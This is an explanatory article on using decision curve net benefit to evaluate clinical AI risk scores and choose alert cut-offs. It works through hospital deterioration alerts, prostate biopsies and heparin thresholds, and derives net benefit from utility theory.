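# Decision Curve Net Benefit as a Metric for AI Systems That Trigger Costly Actions

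## Risk scores, actions and the four possible results

Net benefit measures whether a system that predicts bad outcomes does more good than harm once people act on its predictions. It applies to systems that give each person a risk score and flag those with high scores for an action, such as a biopsy, a course of antibiotics or a visit from an emergency team. The action helps some of the people who receive it, but many of those flagged never needed it, and it always has some downside, such as expense, staff time, discomfort or side effects. Someone has to decide whether to use the system at all and how high a score should trigger a flag.

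American hospitals now face this decision routinely. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) defines predictive AI as statistical analysis and machine learning that classify people or give them a risk score, and reports that 71% of hospitals used it in 2024. The most common use is to predict which inpatients are in danger. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 70% of hospitals used AI for this in 2025.

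The widely available Epic Deterioration Index, part of Epic's records software, is meant to identify ward patients who are about to become critically ill. In 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals, the index alerted rapid response teams, critical care staff who go to a patient's bedside at short notice. Mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% (Perry, 2026, *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*). The hospitals also trained their staff and used alerts in the electronic record, and Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* attributes the fall to the combination. The result is evidence for the programme as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the index flagged the right patients or whether a different setting of the index would have saved more lives with the same number of visits.

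### Scores, cut-offs and results

A risk score is a number that indicates how likely a person is to have some outcome. Some scores are probabilities, such as 12%. Others, like the Epic index, are points on the maker's own scale. The cut-off, a setting in the software, is the score at which the system triggers the action. It may differ from the threshold, which is the probability of the outcome at which acting and not acting are equally good. The threshold reflects a value judgement. Much of the literature uses "threshold" for both.

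In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will deteriorate if nobody intervenes. A model estimates each patient's probability of deteriorating, and the hospital sends a response team to every patient the model flags. With a cut-off of 10%, the model flags 250 patients. Of these, 80 are true positives, who will deteriorate without intervention, and 170 are false positives, whom the team visits unnecessarily. Of the 750 patients the model does not flag, 20 are false negatives, who deteriorate, and the other 730 are true negatives.

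Several common measures are ratios of these counts:

- Prevalence is the share of people who have or will have the outcome, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags, here 80 in 100.
- Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the system leaves alone, here 730 in 900, or 81%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 80 in 250, or 32%.

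Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the outcome, which nobody knows when the alarm goes off. For this reason, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider the positive predictive value more relevant in the clinic. It is the probability of the outcome once a patient has been flagged, which is the situation the nurse faces.

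Moving the cut-off changes all four counts at once.

| Policy | Patients visited | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team to everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Cut-off 5% | 400 | 92 | 308 | 8 | 592 | 92% | 66% |
| Cut-off 10% | 250 | 80 | 170 | 20 | 730 | 80% | 81% |
| Cut-off 20% | 120 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 840 | 60% | 93% |
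| Team to no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 0% | 100% |

The policies in the top and bottom rows need no model. Researchers call them "treat all" and "treat none", whatever the action is. Both can be sensible. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) points out that urologists routinely biopsy every man with a raised level of prostate specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for prostate cancer, and no one whose level is low. A new model has to improve on the better of the two policies.

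The example assumes that every flag sends the team, which hospitals cannot assume. At RWJBarnabas, the software automatically notified the team when a patient's score crossed the highest cut-off, but the team went into action in only 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3% before, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and it doesn't depend on any cut-off. Among patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 15% risk, about 15% deteriorate. The model in the example is calibrated, and readers can check this roughly against the table. Of the 130 patients with scores between 10% and 20%, 20 deteriorate, or 15%. Of the 150 patients with scores between 5% and 10%, 12 deteriorate, or 8%.

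Discrimination is how well the scores separate people who have the outcome from people who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than one who does not. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Joining the points from the table's five rows with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.87.

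### What the AUC leaves open

An AUC of 0.87 would count as good in most medical journals, but it describes the model as a whole and doesn't help the hospital choose between rows of the table. That choice depends on how many needless visits the hospital will accept for each additional patient it reaches in time.

At a 20% cut-off, the team finds 60 patients and makes 60 needless visits, or one for each patient found. With the cut-off lowered to 10%, the team finds 20 more patients and makes 110 more needless visits, or 5.5 for each additional patient. At 5%, it finds another 12 patients and makes another 138 needless visits, or 11.5 for each additional patient. If the team visits everyone without using the model, it finds the last eight patients and makes another 592 needless visits, or 74 for each additional patient.

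A hospital that will accept eight needless visits per patient found should therefore stop at the 10% cut-off. One that will accept 20 should go down to 5%. If a needless visit takes only a minute of a nurse's time and the hospital would accept 100 of them, it should send the team to everyone without running a model. If the team is so stretched that one needless visit does more harm than one timely visit does good, the hospital should leave the system off. The AUC is 0.87 for every row of the table, even though each row is the best choice for some hospital.

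Real warning scores present the same choice. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six of them on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. In 4.6% of those stays the patient deteriorated, meaning they were transferred from the ward to intensive care or died on the ward. The Epic index had an AUC of 0.81. At a cut-off of 41 points it flagged 121,471 stays and caught 13,685 deteriorations. At 54 points it flagged 37,996 and caught 8,967. The lower cut-off caught 4,718 more deteriorations and raised 78,757 more false alarms, or about 17 for each extra deterioration caught. Researchers have not settled on one cut-off either. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* lists evaluations of the index at cut-offs of 41, 54, 60 and 69.

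These counts also depend on what is treated as a case. The figures above treat each hospital stay as one case. Edelson and colleagues also treated each reading of the score as a case and checked whether the patient deteriorated within the next 24 hours. On that basis, the Epic index's sensitivity at 41 points drops from 82% to 51%, and the share of correct flags drops from 11% to 6%. To weigh catches against false alarms, one has to know which count matches the visits staff would make.

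In the same data, a machine learning score called eCART, at its higher cut-off, caught 1,473 more deteriorations than the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a simple points system that a nurse can add up by hand, and flagged 4,809 fewer patients. eCART was better on both counts, so the choice there requires no weighing. At the lower cut-offs, eCART caught 66 fewer deteriorations but flagged 41,540 fewer patients. Most hospitals would probably accept that trade, since false alarms can pull nurses and intensive care beds away from patients who need them more. But they would still have to weigh the additional missed deteriorations against the avoided false alarms, and eCART's higher AUC (0.90 against 0.83) does not settle that choice.

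The comparison with treat all and treat none can go wrong in a less obvious way. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives the example of 100 men with raised PSA, 25 of whom have an aggressive tumour. Their doctors can biopsy all of them, or only the 72 who test positive for a new marker, 22 of whom have an aggressive tumour. The marker therefore has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 33%. Using it avoids 25 needless biopsies but misses three aggressive tumours, a ratio of about eight to one.

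Suppose a urologist would do up to ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, and so accepts nine needless biopsies per cancer found. Using the marker avoids only eight needless biopsies for each cancer missed, so the men are better off if everyone has the biopsy. A colleague who would do no more than five biopsies per cancer should use the marker, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both doctors.

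The AUC also doesn't measure the size of the predicted risks, because it depends only on their order. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its predictions by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would get an estimate so low that her doctors would advise against advanced surgery. In the hospital example, dividing every risk by ten leaves the AUC at 0.87, but a patient whose true risk is 40% now scores 4%, which is below all three cut-offs. At a cut-off of 10%, the team visits no patients, including the 100 who deteriorate.

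The AUC is still a valid measure of discrimination. Van Calster and colleagues defend it against critics who call it misleading when the outcome is rare, and they want researchers to keep reporting it. But they object to using it to judge whether a model is useful, because no AUC value is high enough to show that. Good calibration isn't enough either, since the model in the hospital example is calibrated and that still leaves a choice among the five rows.

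### The origin of decision curves

In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) proposed a way to make this choice explicit. Accuracy measures did not account for the consequences of acting on a prediction, and a full decision analysis often required researchers to collect more information. Their method needs only the data used to test the model and a range of plausible thresholds. Net benefit is the count of true positives minus the count of false positives, with the false positives weighted by how much harm each one does. A decision curve plots net benefit across the thresholds, alongside lines for treating everyone and treating no one. They tried the method on models that predict whether a prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles. By May 2019 the paper had more than 1,000 citations, although Vickers and colleagues acknowledged that some people who presented decision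 curves on their slides said they did not understand them.

The method matters for AI systems because hospitals now use many such scores and mostly check them for things other than net benefit. Chang and colleagues found that, among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. Neither check weighs timely visits against needless ones. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the *Lancet Digital Health* version of Van Calster's guidance, recommends that researchers always report a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve, alongside the AUC, a calibration plot and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the outcome.

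## What a threshold says about harm and benefit

A hospital that will make up to eight needless visits to reach one more patient in time has in effect chosen a threshold of one in nine, or 11%, because one of the nine visits is timely. It is willing to visit any patient whose chance of deteriorating is at least that high. A hospital that will make up to 20 needless visits has a threshold of one in 21, or just under 5%. A short derivation from decision theory shows why the number of false alarms people will accept and the probability at which they will act express the same preference.

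### From four utilities to one ratio

Decision theorists give each possible result a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. Let uTP, uFP, uFN and uTN be the utilities of a true positive, a false positive, a false negative and a true negative, and let p be the probability that a particular patient will have the outcome. Acting on this patient produces a true positive with probability p and a false positive with probability 1 − p. Not acting produces a false negative or a true negative with the same probabilities. The expected utilities are therefore:

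acting: p × uTP + (1 − p) × uFP

not acting: p × uFN + (1 − p) × uTN

The threshold t is the value of p that makes the two equal. Setting them equal and collecting terms gives

t × (uTP − uFN) = (1 − t) × (uTN − uFP)

and dividing both sides by (1 − t) and by (uTP − uFN) gives

t/(1 − t) = (uTN − uFP)/(uTP − uFN)

The odds of the threshold, which are the harm weight, equal the harm of acting on someone who did not need it divided by the benefit of acting on someone who did.

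Suppose the hospital rates outcomes from 0 to 100. It gives 100 to a patient who stays well without a visit, 99 to one who stays well but has a needless visit, 60 to one who deteriorates without a visit, and 69 to one who deteriorates but gets a timely visit. The harm of a needless visit is 1 and the benefit of a timely one is 9, so the threshold odds are 1/9 and the threshold is 10%. For a patient with a 10% risk, a visit and no visit both have an expected utility of 96. At a risk of 15%, a visit is better (94.5 against 94). At 5%, it is worse (97.5 against 98).

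At a threshold of 10%, one true positive is worth nine false positives. A lower threshold gives missed cases more weight. At a threshold of 50%, one needless action does as much harm as one needed action does good.

The hospital wrote down four utilities, but its choice depends on only one ratio. The team can decide only whether a patient gets a visit, so what matters is the difference between uTP and uFN for patients who would deteriorate, and between uTN and uFP for those who would stay well. The unit of the scale is arbitrary, which leaves only the ratio of these two differences. In *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves*, Lee and Wu (2016) call this good news for decision makers, because four utilities are hard to determine. In *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, Rárosi, Boda and colleagues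 (2019) say that in most medical applications nobody can measure the gain from a correct decision or the loss from a wrong one, but people can still make an acceptable assumption about the ratio.

This simplification discards the size of the stakes. A harm of 1 and a benefit of 9 give a threshold of 10%, and so do a harm of 0.01 and a benefit of 0.09. The same 10% threshold could apply to an alarm that saves lives or to one that spares patients a little discomfort, so it can't show whether either alarm is worth its purchase price.

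### Tornadoes and treatments

The American logician C. S. Peirce was probably the first person to write down a score of this kind, in response to a dispute about tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) tells the story. In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", of which 96.6% were correct. G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley had predicted 100 tornadoes, of which 28 occurred, and had missed another 23.

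Peirce's *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (1884) proposed a measure of skill equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It also gave a formula for the average profit per prediction, which multiplies the number of true positives by the profit from each, subtracts the number of false positives times the loss from each, and divides the result by the number of predictions. With Finley's figures, the profit is positive if a correct warning gains more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times what a false one loses. Anyone who valued correct warnings that highly would therefore have benefited from Finley's forecasts, even though always predicting "no" would have been correct more often.

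Peirce's formula scores a set of forecasts after the event. The threshold, which a doctor uses to decide when to act, came into medicine in 1975, when the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a cost-benefit analysis of treatment decisions in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *The threshold model revisited* explains that they used the same two expected utilities as above to find the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating.

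A test or a risk model gives the doctor a third option, which is to let its result decide whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the first, and treat without testing above the second. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) gives the losses from each option in a compact form that readers can apply to the hospital's model. At the 10% cut-off, the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 81%. If one timely visit is worth nine needless ones and running the model adds no burden, the two thresholds are about 2.6% and 31%. The hospital should therefore leave the system off on a ward where fewer than 2.6% of patients deteriorate, and visit everyone on a ward where more than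 31% do. Both figures assume that the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same on every ward.

### Cut-offs that nobody derived from a threshold

The threshold depends only on the consequences of visiting and not visiting, so it would be the same if the hospital had no model. If the score is a calibrated probability, the cut-off should equal the threshold because this gives the highest expected utility, as Lee and Wu point out. Developers often choose cut-offs in other ways, each of which implies a harm weight that nobody discussed.

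One popular rule picks the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) shows that this rule amounts to choosing a threshold equal to the prevalence. The rule therefore gives little weight to false alarms when the outcome is rare and a great deal when it is common, regardless of how the action affects people. Rousson and Zumbrunn fitted a model of death from coronary heart disease to data on 4,658 people in the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of it within 30 years. The rule put the cut-off at 30.6%. Using the model at this cut-off was worse than treating everyone for doctors whose own threshold was much lower, and worse than treating no one for doctors whose threshold was much higher.

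Other cut-offs are software defaults. *Machine learning-based early detection of abnormal heart rate in critically ill patients* (2026) evaluates its models at a probability of 0.5, which implies that a needless alarm does as much harm as a needed one does good. The hospital's alarm instead goes off when a reading is more than 10% away from the predicted value. Even researchers who plot decision curves sometimes choose the range of thresholds on statistical grounds. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* (2026) uses the prevalence of 67.5% plus or minus 20 percentage points. At the top of that range, 87.5%, one false positive does as much harm as seven true positives do good. This would be a strange valuation for a screening test, where a false positive usually leads to further assessment.

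### How people arrive at a threshold

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to ask doctors how many people they would treat or test to help one. Vickers and colleagues quote a urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which gives a threshold of 10%. He can imagine colleagues using a threshold as low as 6% or 7%, and patients who are older or dislike medical procedures choosing one as high as 15%. He rules out anything below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection and he thinks a man's risk of cancer should be higher than that. This reasoning depends on how bad an infection is compared with a late diagnosis. A threshold of 4% would be right if infection were the only harm and were exactly as bad as a late diagnosis. If an infection is less bad than that, infections alone cannot justify the 5% limit.

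The question "how many to find one?" is also easy to misread. It can refer to the average over everyone who has the procedure or to the last group the doctor is willing to include, and the threshold depends on the last group. In the hospital example, the 10% cut-off leads to 250 visits and finds 80 patients, or about three visits per patient found. But patients who score just above the cut-off have a 10% risk, so the team has to make about ten visits to find one of them. A manager who wants an average of no more than about three visits per patient found would accept the 10% cut-off. An analyst who mistook that average for the threshold would set the cut-off at 33%, and the team would miss at least 40 of the 100 patients.

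Some researchers avoid asking people to state a threshold as a number. *Variability of physicians' thresholds for neuroimaging in children with recurrent headache* (2014) asked doctors to imagine themselves on a guideline committee and say whether children should have a brain scan at each of six risks of disease, from 50% down to 0.01%. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (2010) recommends visual scales, because older techniques such as the standard gamble, in which people choose between a certain result and a lottery, take longer and can bias the answers. In one version, doctors mark how much they would regret failing to treat a patient who needed it and treating one who did not. Marks of 90 and 10 give a threshold of 10%. Researchers can also ask patients. *How the Results of a Randomized Trial of Catheter-Directed Thrombolysis versus Anticoagulation* (2019) sent parallel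 surveys about treating clots in the lungs to physicians and to patients, their families and friends.

Lee and Wu advise researchers to take the threshold from a clinical guideline where one exists, and otherwise to convene experts or run a survey. But the guidelines on preventing venous thromboembolism (VTE), blood clots that form in the veins of hospital patients, recommend heparin only for patients at "high risk", without giving a probability. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, tried several ways to determine that probability at ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals.

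They contacted 434 hospital doctors and analysed the answers of 214. The doctors used a slider from 0% to 10% to mark the probability of a clot that they considered high risk. The median answer was 5% and the range was 1% to 10%, though some doctors might have gone higher if the slider had allowed it. The doctors also gave the largest number of patients they would treat to prevent one clot. The median was 50, the middle half of the answers ran from 20 to 100, and the full range, after the removal of two outliers, was 1 to 1,000.

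Because heparin does not prevent every clot, an answer of 50 gives a threshold of 1 in 50, or 2%, divided by the share of clots that the drug prevents. Mittman and colleagues report a threshold of 5.4%, which corresponds to the 37% efficacy given in an earlier version of the study. The 46% efficacy in the published article would give 4.3%.

They compared these answers with the records of 47,889 patients and with a published cost-effectiveness model. Each threshold determines the corresponding value in the table's false-positive column.

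| How Mittman and colleagues obtained the threshold | Threshold | False positives that equal one true positive | Patients at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers on how many to treat | 5.4% | 18 | 3.4% |
| Clot rate at the cut-off of the Padua score, a points system | 1.5% | 66 | 19% |
| Risk at which half of patients received heparin | 1.25% | 79 | 26% |
| Cost-effectiveness at $100,000 per year of healthy life | 1.0% | 99 | 30% |
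| Youden index | 0.9% | 110 | 35% |
| Health effects only, ignoring cost | 0.3% | 332 | 100% |

Mittman and colleagues suggest a range of 0.9% to 1.5% because four of the six results fall within it. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. About 1% of the patients had a clot, and the Youden index tends to give a threshold close to the prevalence, so its closeness to the cost-effectiveness result is probably a coincidence. The Padua cut-off also came from a statistical criterion. Only the doctors' answers, their behaviour and the two decision-model results in the table are based on weighing harm against benefit, and those range from 0.3% to 5.4%.

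We can check the lowest figure against trial effects. In the calculations by Mittman and colleagues, giving heparin to every eligible patient causes about 1.6 extra major bleeds per 1,000 people treated and prevents 46% of clots. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, harm and benefit balance at a clot risk of 0.16%/0.46, or 0.35%. If a bleed is twice as bad, they balance at 0.7%. Trials can supply the rates, but someone still has to judge how bad a bleed is compared with a clot. *When should an effective treatment be used?* does a similar calculation using the number of patients treated per event prevented, and includes the costs of therapy and its adverse effects.

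### What the derivation assumes about people

The derivation assumes that a person has one threshold and acts on it. The Cleveland doctors put the threshold for high risk at 5%, but their prescribing implied a threshold of 1.25%. Their real point of indifference may have been even lower, since they gave heparin to 61% of patients and only 26% had a predicted risk above 1.25%. The gap may arise partly because the doctors were asked what counts as high risk, not when they would treat, and partly because hospital quality measures had rewarded giving heparin for years.

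In a controlled setting, doctors respond to harm and benefit as the theory predicts. In *How do physicians decide to treat* (2014), Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, case descriptions of a clot in the lung and of acute leukaemia, and varied the ratio of benefit to harm. Fewer participants chose treatment as the ratio fell. But a model that added intuition and anticipated regret explained their choices better than expected utility did, even though the descriptions included the threshold that expected utility implied. A threshold may also be a range of probabilities rather than a single point. *An online international comparison of thresholds for triggering a negative response* (2019), a plan for a study of how family doctors recognise patients near the end of life, proposes to infer each doctor's threshold from 20 cases and measure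 the zone below it where the answers are inconsistent.

The harm and benefit in the formula also have to include every consequence that matters. If only half of the timely visits in the hospital example did any good, the average benefit would drop from 9 to 4.5 and the threshold would rise from 10% to 18%. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, extend Pauker and Kassirer's model to treatments that may fail, and obtain a higher threshold. *The threshold model revisited* corrects the classic model for counting the outcome twice when the outcome is part of the definition of the disease. The corrected threshold is the same or lower. A doctor who departs from the textbook threshold may therefore be reasoning well about a consequence the textbook left out.

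Money is the most contested item in a threshold. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) observed that the right cut-off for a test depends on whether the physician is concerned with harm to health or financial costs. In the heparin example, including financial costs raises the threshold from 0.3% to 1.0%. A patient with a risk of 0.5% who pays nothing would want the drug, but a payer with a limit of $100,000 per year of healthy life would refuse it because, compared with using a threshold of 0.9%, treating every eligible patient means giving heparin to 1,035 more people for each clot or bleed avoided. The patient and the payer count different things, so no single threshold can represent both.

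The formula also treats every false positive as equally harmful. Mittman and colleagues had to depart from this by withholding heparin from the 13% of patients at high risk of bleeding. A needless biopsy is worse for a frail man than for a healthy one. Harm can also grow with the number of alerts, because a needless visit is worse when the team is busy. The formula can use average harm and benefit, but these averages may change when the cut-off moves and the system flags different people.

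Vickers and colleagues accept much of this variation and address it by examining a range of thresholds. In their view, investigators don't have to find the correct threshold or consult each patient, as long as the range covers the preferences that reasonable patients and doctors might have. That works for a study of whether a model is useful in general, but not for a hospital that must enter one number in the settings.

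### Who chooses when the software comes with a cut-off

Decision theory assumed from the start that people decide according to their own values. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) noted that the theory's clinical applications mainly concerned how an individual should choose, whereas health planning often involves group decisions. An AI system with a fixed threshold applies one valuation of harm and benefit to every patient in every hospital that does not change it, and the people who chose the threshold may never meet those patients.

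*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) is a typical case. It tested VUNO Med-FundusDx, commercial software that looks for three diseases in photographs of the retina. The software's cut-offs were set before the study to catch 99% of cases of each disease, on the grounds that a missed case is generally worse than a false alarm. Most people would agree, but this does not establish how much worse, and a 99% target does not limit the number of false alarms for each extra case caught. The same target probably implies a different threshold for each disease, because the diseases differ in how common they are and how easily the software recognises them.

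*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) describes a programme called PREDICT in which the clinical team chooses the cut-off. Developers show the team a table with the number of alerts, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity at several cut-offs. The team then weighs staff effort and alert burden against the consequences of a missed case. Team members know the ward, but they also bear the workload. Patients, who bear the consequences of a missed case, may weigh the two differently.

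Local control also matters for a technical reason, because the same weighing of harm and benefit can require different cut-offs at different sites. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) found that the best cut-off for one breast-screening system was 16 on images from Philips machines, 30 on GE and 37 on Siemens. Using separate cut-offs reduced the share of flagged scans from 18.6% to 12.7% without reducing the number of cancers detected. In *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026), the configured cut-off of 0.72 was so high for a new group of patients that the system raised almost no alerts, although its scores still ranked patients well. A vendor that ships one cut-off to every site therefore can't apply even its own weighing of harm and benefit consistently.

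Hospitals can use results from their own patients to work out what threshold a cut-off implies. In the Yale New Haven data, lowering the Epic index's cut-off from 54 to 41 points added about 17 false alarms for each extra deterioration caught. A hospital that chooses 41 over 54 is therefore acting as though its threshold were below one in 18, or about 6%. Its doctors, managers and patients can discuss whether they agree with that figure, which would be hard to do with a cut-off of 41 points.

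## How net benefit and the decision curve are calculated

Once a hospital has a threshold, it can score every policy in the table by its net benefit. This is the policy's average utility, rescaled so that treating no one scores zero and each true positive counts as one. The calculation needs only the number of people, the numbers of true and false positives, and the threshold.

### From expected utility to net benefit

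Suppose a hospital applies a policy to n people, D of whom have the outcome, and let TP, FP, FN and TN be the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. With the same four utilities as before, the average utility per person is

(TP × uTP + FP × uFP + FN × uFN + TN × uTN)/n

Everyone with the outcome is either a true positive or a false negative, so FN = D − TP. In the same way, TN = (n − D) − FP. Substituting these and collecting terms gives

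[D × uFN + (n − D) × uTN]/n + (TP/n) × (uTP − uFN) − (FP/n) × (uTN − uFP)

The term in square brackets, divided by n, is the average utility of treating no one. It is the same for every policy, so it cancels out of any comparison, and dropping it sets treat none to zero. What remains is the benefit of the true positives minus the harm of the false positives. Dividing both by uTP − uFN, the benefit of one true positive, fixes the unit. Each false positive then costs (uTN − uFP)/(uTP − uFN), which equals the odds of the threshold. The result is

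NB(t) = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The hospital that rated outcomes from 0 to 100 can use its ratings to check the formula. The average utility is 96.55 for the 10% cut-off and 96 for treat none. Dividing the difference of 0.55 by 9, the benefit of a timely visit, gives a net benefit of 0.061. The formula gives the same result from the counts: 0.080 − 0.170/9 = 0.061.

*A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* (2021) does the same with prostate biopsies. A man without high-grade cancer has a utility of 1 if he avoids a biopsy and 0.95 if he has one. A man with high-grade cancer has a utility of 0.8 if a biopsy finds it and 0.35 if it goes undetected. The ratio of harm to benefit is therefore 0.05 to 0.45, which gives a threshold of 10%. (The post prints this ratio upside down, as a reader noted in the comments.) Biopsying every man has an expected utility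 of 0.9161, and biopsying no one has 0.8529. Dividing the difference by 0.45 gives a net benefit of 0.14 for biopsying everyone. A fuller analysis that separated low-grade cancer from benign findings and allowed for minor and major complications would need utilities for 12 outcomes. Net benefit requires only the threshold, although whoever chooses it has to take those complications into account.

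Peirce's formula for the average profit per prediction has the same structure and becomes net benefit when the profit from a correct warning is set to one. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, derive the modern version from a benefit for each person with the outcome and a harm for each person without it. They point out that the derivation assumes neither the average benefit nor the average harm varies with predicted risk. Otherwise, a single harm weight would not fit everyone the model flags.

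### What a net benefit of 0.061 means

At a threshold of 5%, the harm weight is 1/19, and the model in the hospital example has a net benefit of 0.092 − 0.308/19 = 0.076. At 10%, the harm weight is 1/9 and the net benefit is 0.061. At 20%, the harm weight is 1/4 and the net benefit is 0.060 − 0.060/4 = 0.045. Each calculation uses the counts obtained when the model's cut-off equals the threshold.

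Net benefit is measured in true positives per person. With a threshold of 10%, the team reaches 80 patients in time for every 1,000 and makes 170 needless visits. The net benefit is 0.061, which means the hospital should value this result as highly as reaching 61 patients per 1,000 with no needless visits. Vickers and colleagues compare the calculation to that of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. The importer has to convert the expenditure into dollars before subtracting it from the income, and the harm weight corresponds to the exchange rate.

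A difference of 0.01 in net benefit between two models is equivalent to one more true positive per 100 people, with no change in false positives. Dividing the difference by the harm weight converts it to false positives. At a threshold of 5%, a difference of 0.01 is equivalent to 19 fewer false positives per 100 people, with no change in true positives. At 10% it is equivalent to nine fewer, and at 20% to four fewer, because each false positive has a larger harm weight at higher thresholds.

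A model with a positive net benefit is better than treating no one, but it may still be worse than treating everyone. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* illustrates this with the marker that finds 22 of 25 aggressive tumours and leads to 50 needless biopsies per 100 men. For the urologist who would do up to ten biopsies to find one such tumour, the marker has a net benefit of 0.164, equivalent to finding 164 aggressive tumours per 1,000 men with no needless biopsies. Biopsying every man is slightly better, with a net benefit of 0.167. For the colleague who would do no more than five, the marker is better, with a net benefit of 0.095 compared with 0.063 for biopsying everyone.

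The formula also works for scores that are not probabilities, since it needs only the counts at a cut-off. In the Yale New Haven data, a hospital with a threshold of 10% would get a net benefit of 0.005 from the Epic index at 41 points and 0.016 at 54 points. The higher cut-off is better by the equivalent of catching 11 more deteriorations per 1,000 stays. At a threshold of 5%, the lower cut-off is slightly better, with a net benefit of 0.022 against 0.021.

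### Drawing the curve

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) describe how to calculate a decision curve in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*. The analyst picks a threshold, classifies everyone with a predicted probability at or above it as positive, counts the true and false positives, and calculates net benefit. Repeating this for a range of thresholds produces the curve. The analyst then does the same for every other model and for treat all, which is equivalent to a model that gives everyone a probability of 1. A test with only two results has the same true and false positives at every threshold, so only the harm weight changes.

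Moving along a model's curve therefore changes both the weight on false positives and which people the model flags. To separate the two effects, the following table scores each policy in the hospital example at three thresholds.

| Policy | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team to everyone | 0.053 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Cut-off 5% | 0.076 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| Cut-off 10% | 0.071 | 0.061 | 0.038 |
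| Cut-off 20% | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.045 |
| Team to no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's decision curve passes through 0.076, 0.061 and 0.045, the net benefits where the cut-off equals the threshold. Each is the highest value in its column, as it should be for a calibrated model.

The table also shows why a calibrated model's curve cannot rise from left to right. A hospital with a threshold and cut-off of 20% has a net benefit of 0.045. If it lowers its threshold to 5% but keeps the cut-off, the same false positives count for less and net benefit rises to 0.057. If it then lowers the cut-off to 5% as well, net benefit rises to 0.076, because a calibrated model does best when the cut-off equals the threshold. Neither step can reduce net benefit, whatever the two thresholds are. A rising curve is therefore a sign of poor calibration or, in a small study, of chance.

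The maximum net benefit equals the prevalence, here 0.1. A perfect model would find all 100 patients in every 1,000 and make no needless visits, so its curve would be a flat line at 0.1. The treat-all curve also starts at 0.1, because a false positive counts as harmless at a threshold of zero. It then falls increasingly fast, reaching −0.8 at a threshold of 50%, so charts usually cut off the vertical axis a little below zero.

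Treat all has a net benefit of P − (1 − P) × t/(1 − t), where P is the prevalence and t is the threshold. This falls as t rises and crosses zero at t = P. Without a model, everyone is assigned the same risk, P, so acting and not acting are equally good at that threshold. A model has to improve on treat all at thresholds below P and on treat none at thresholds above P.

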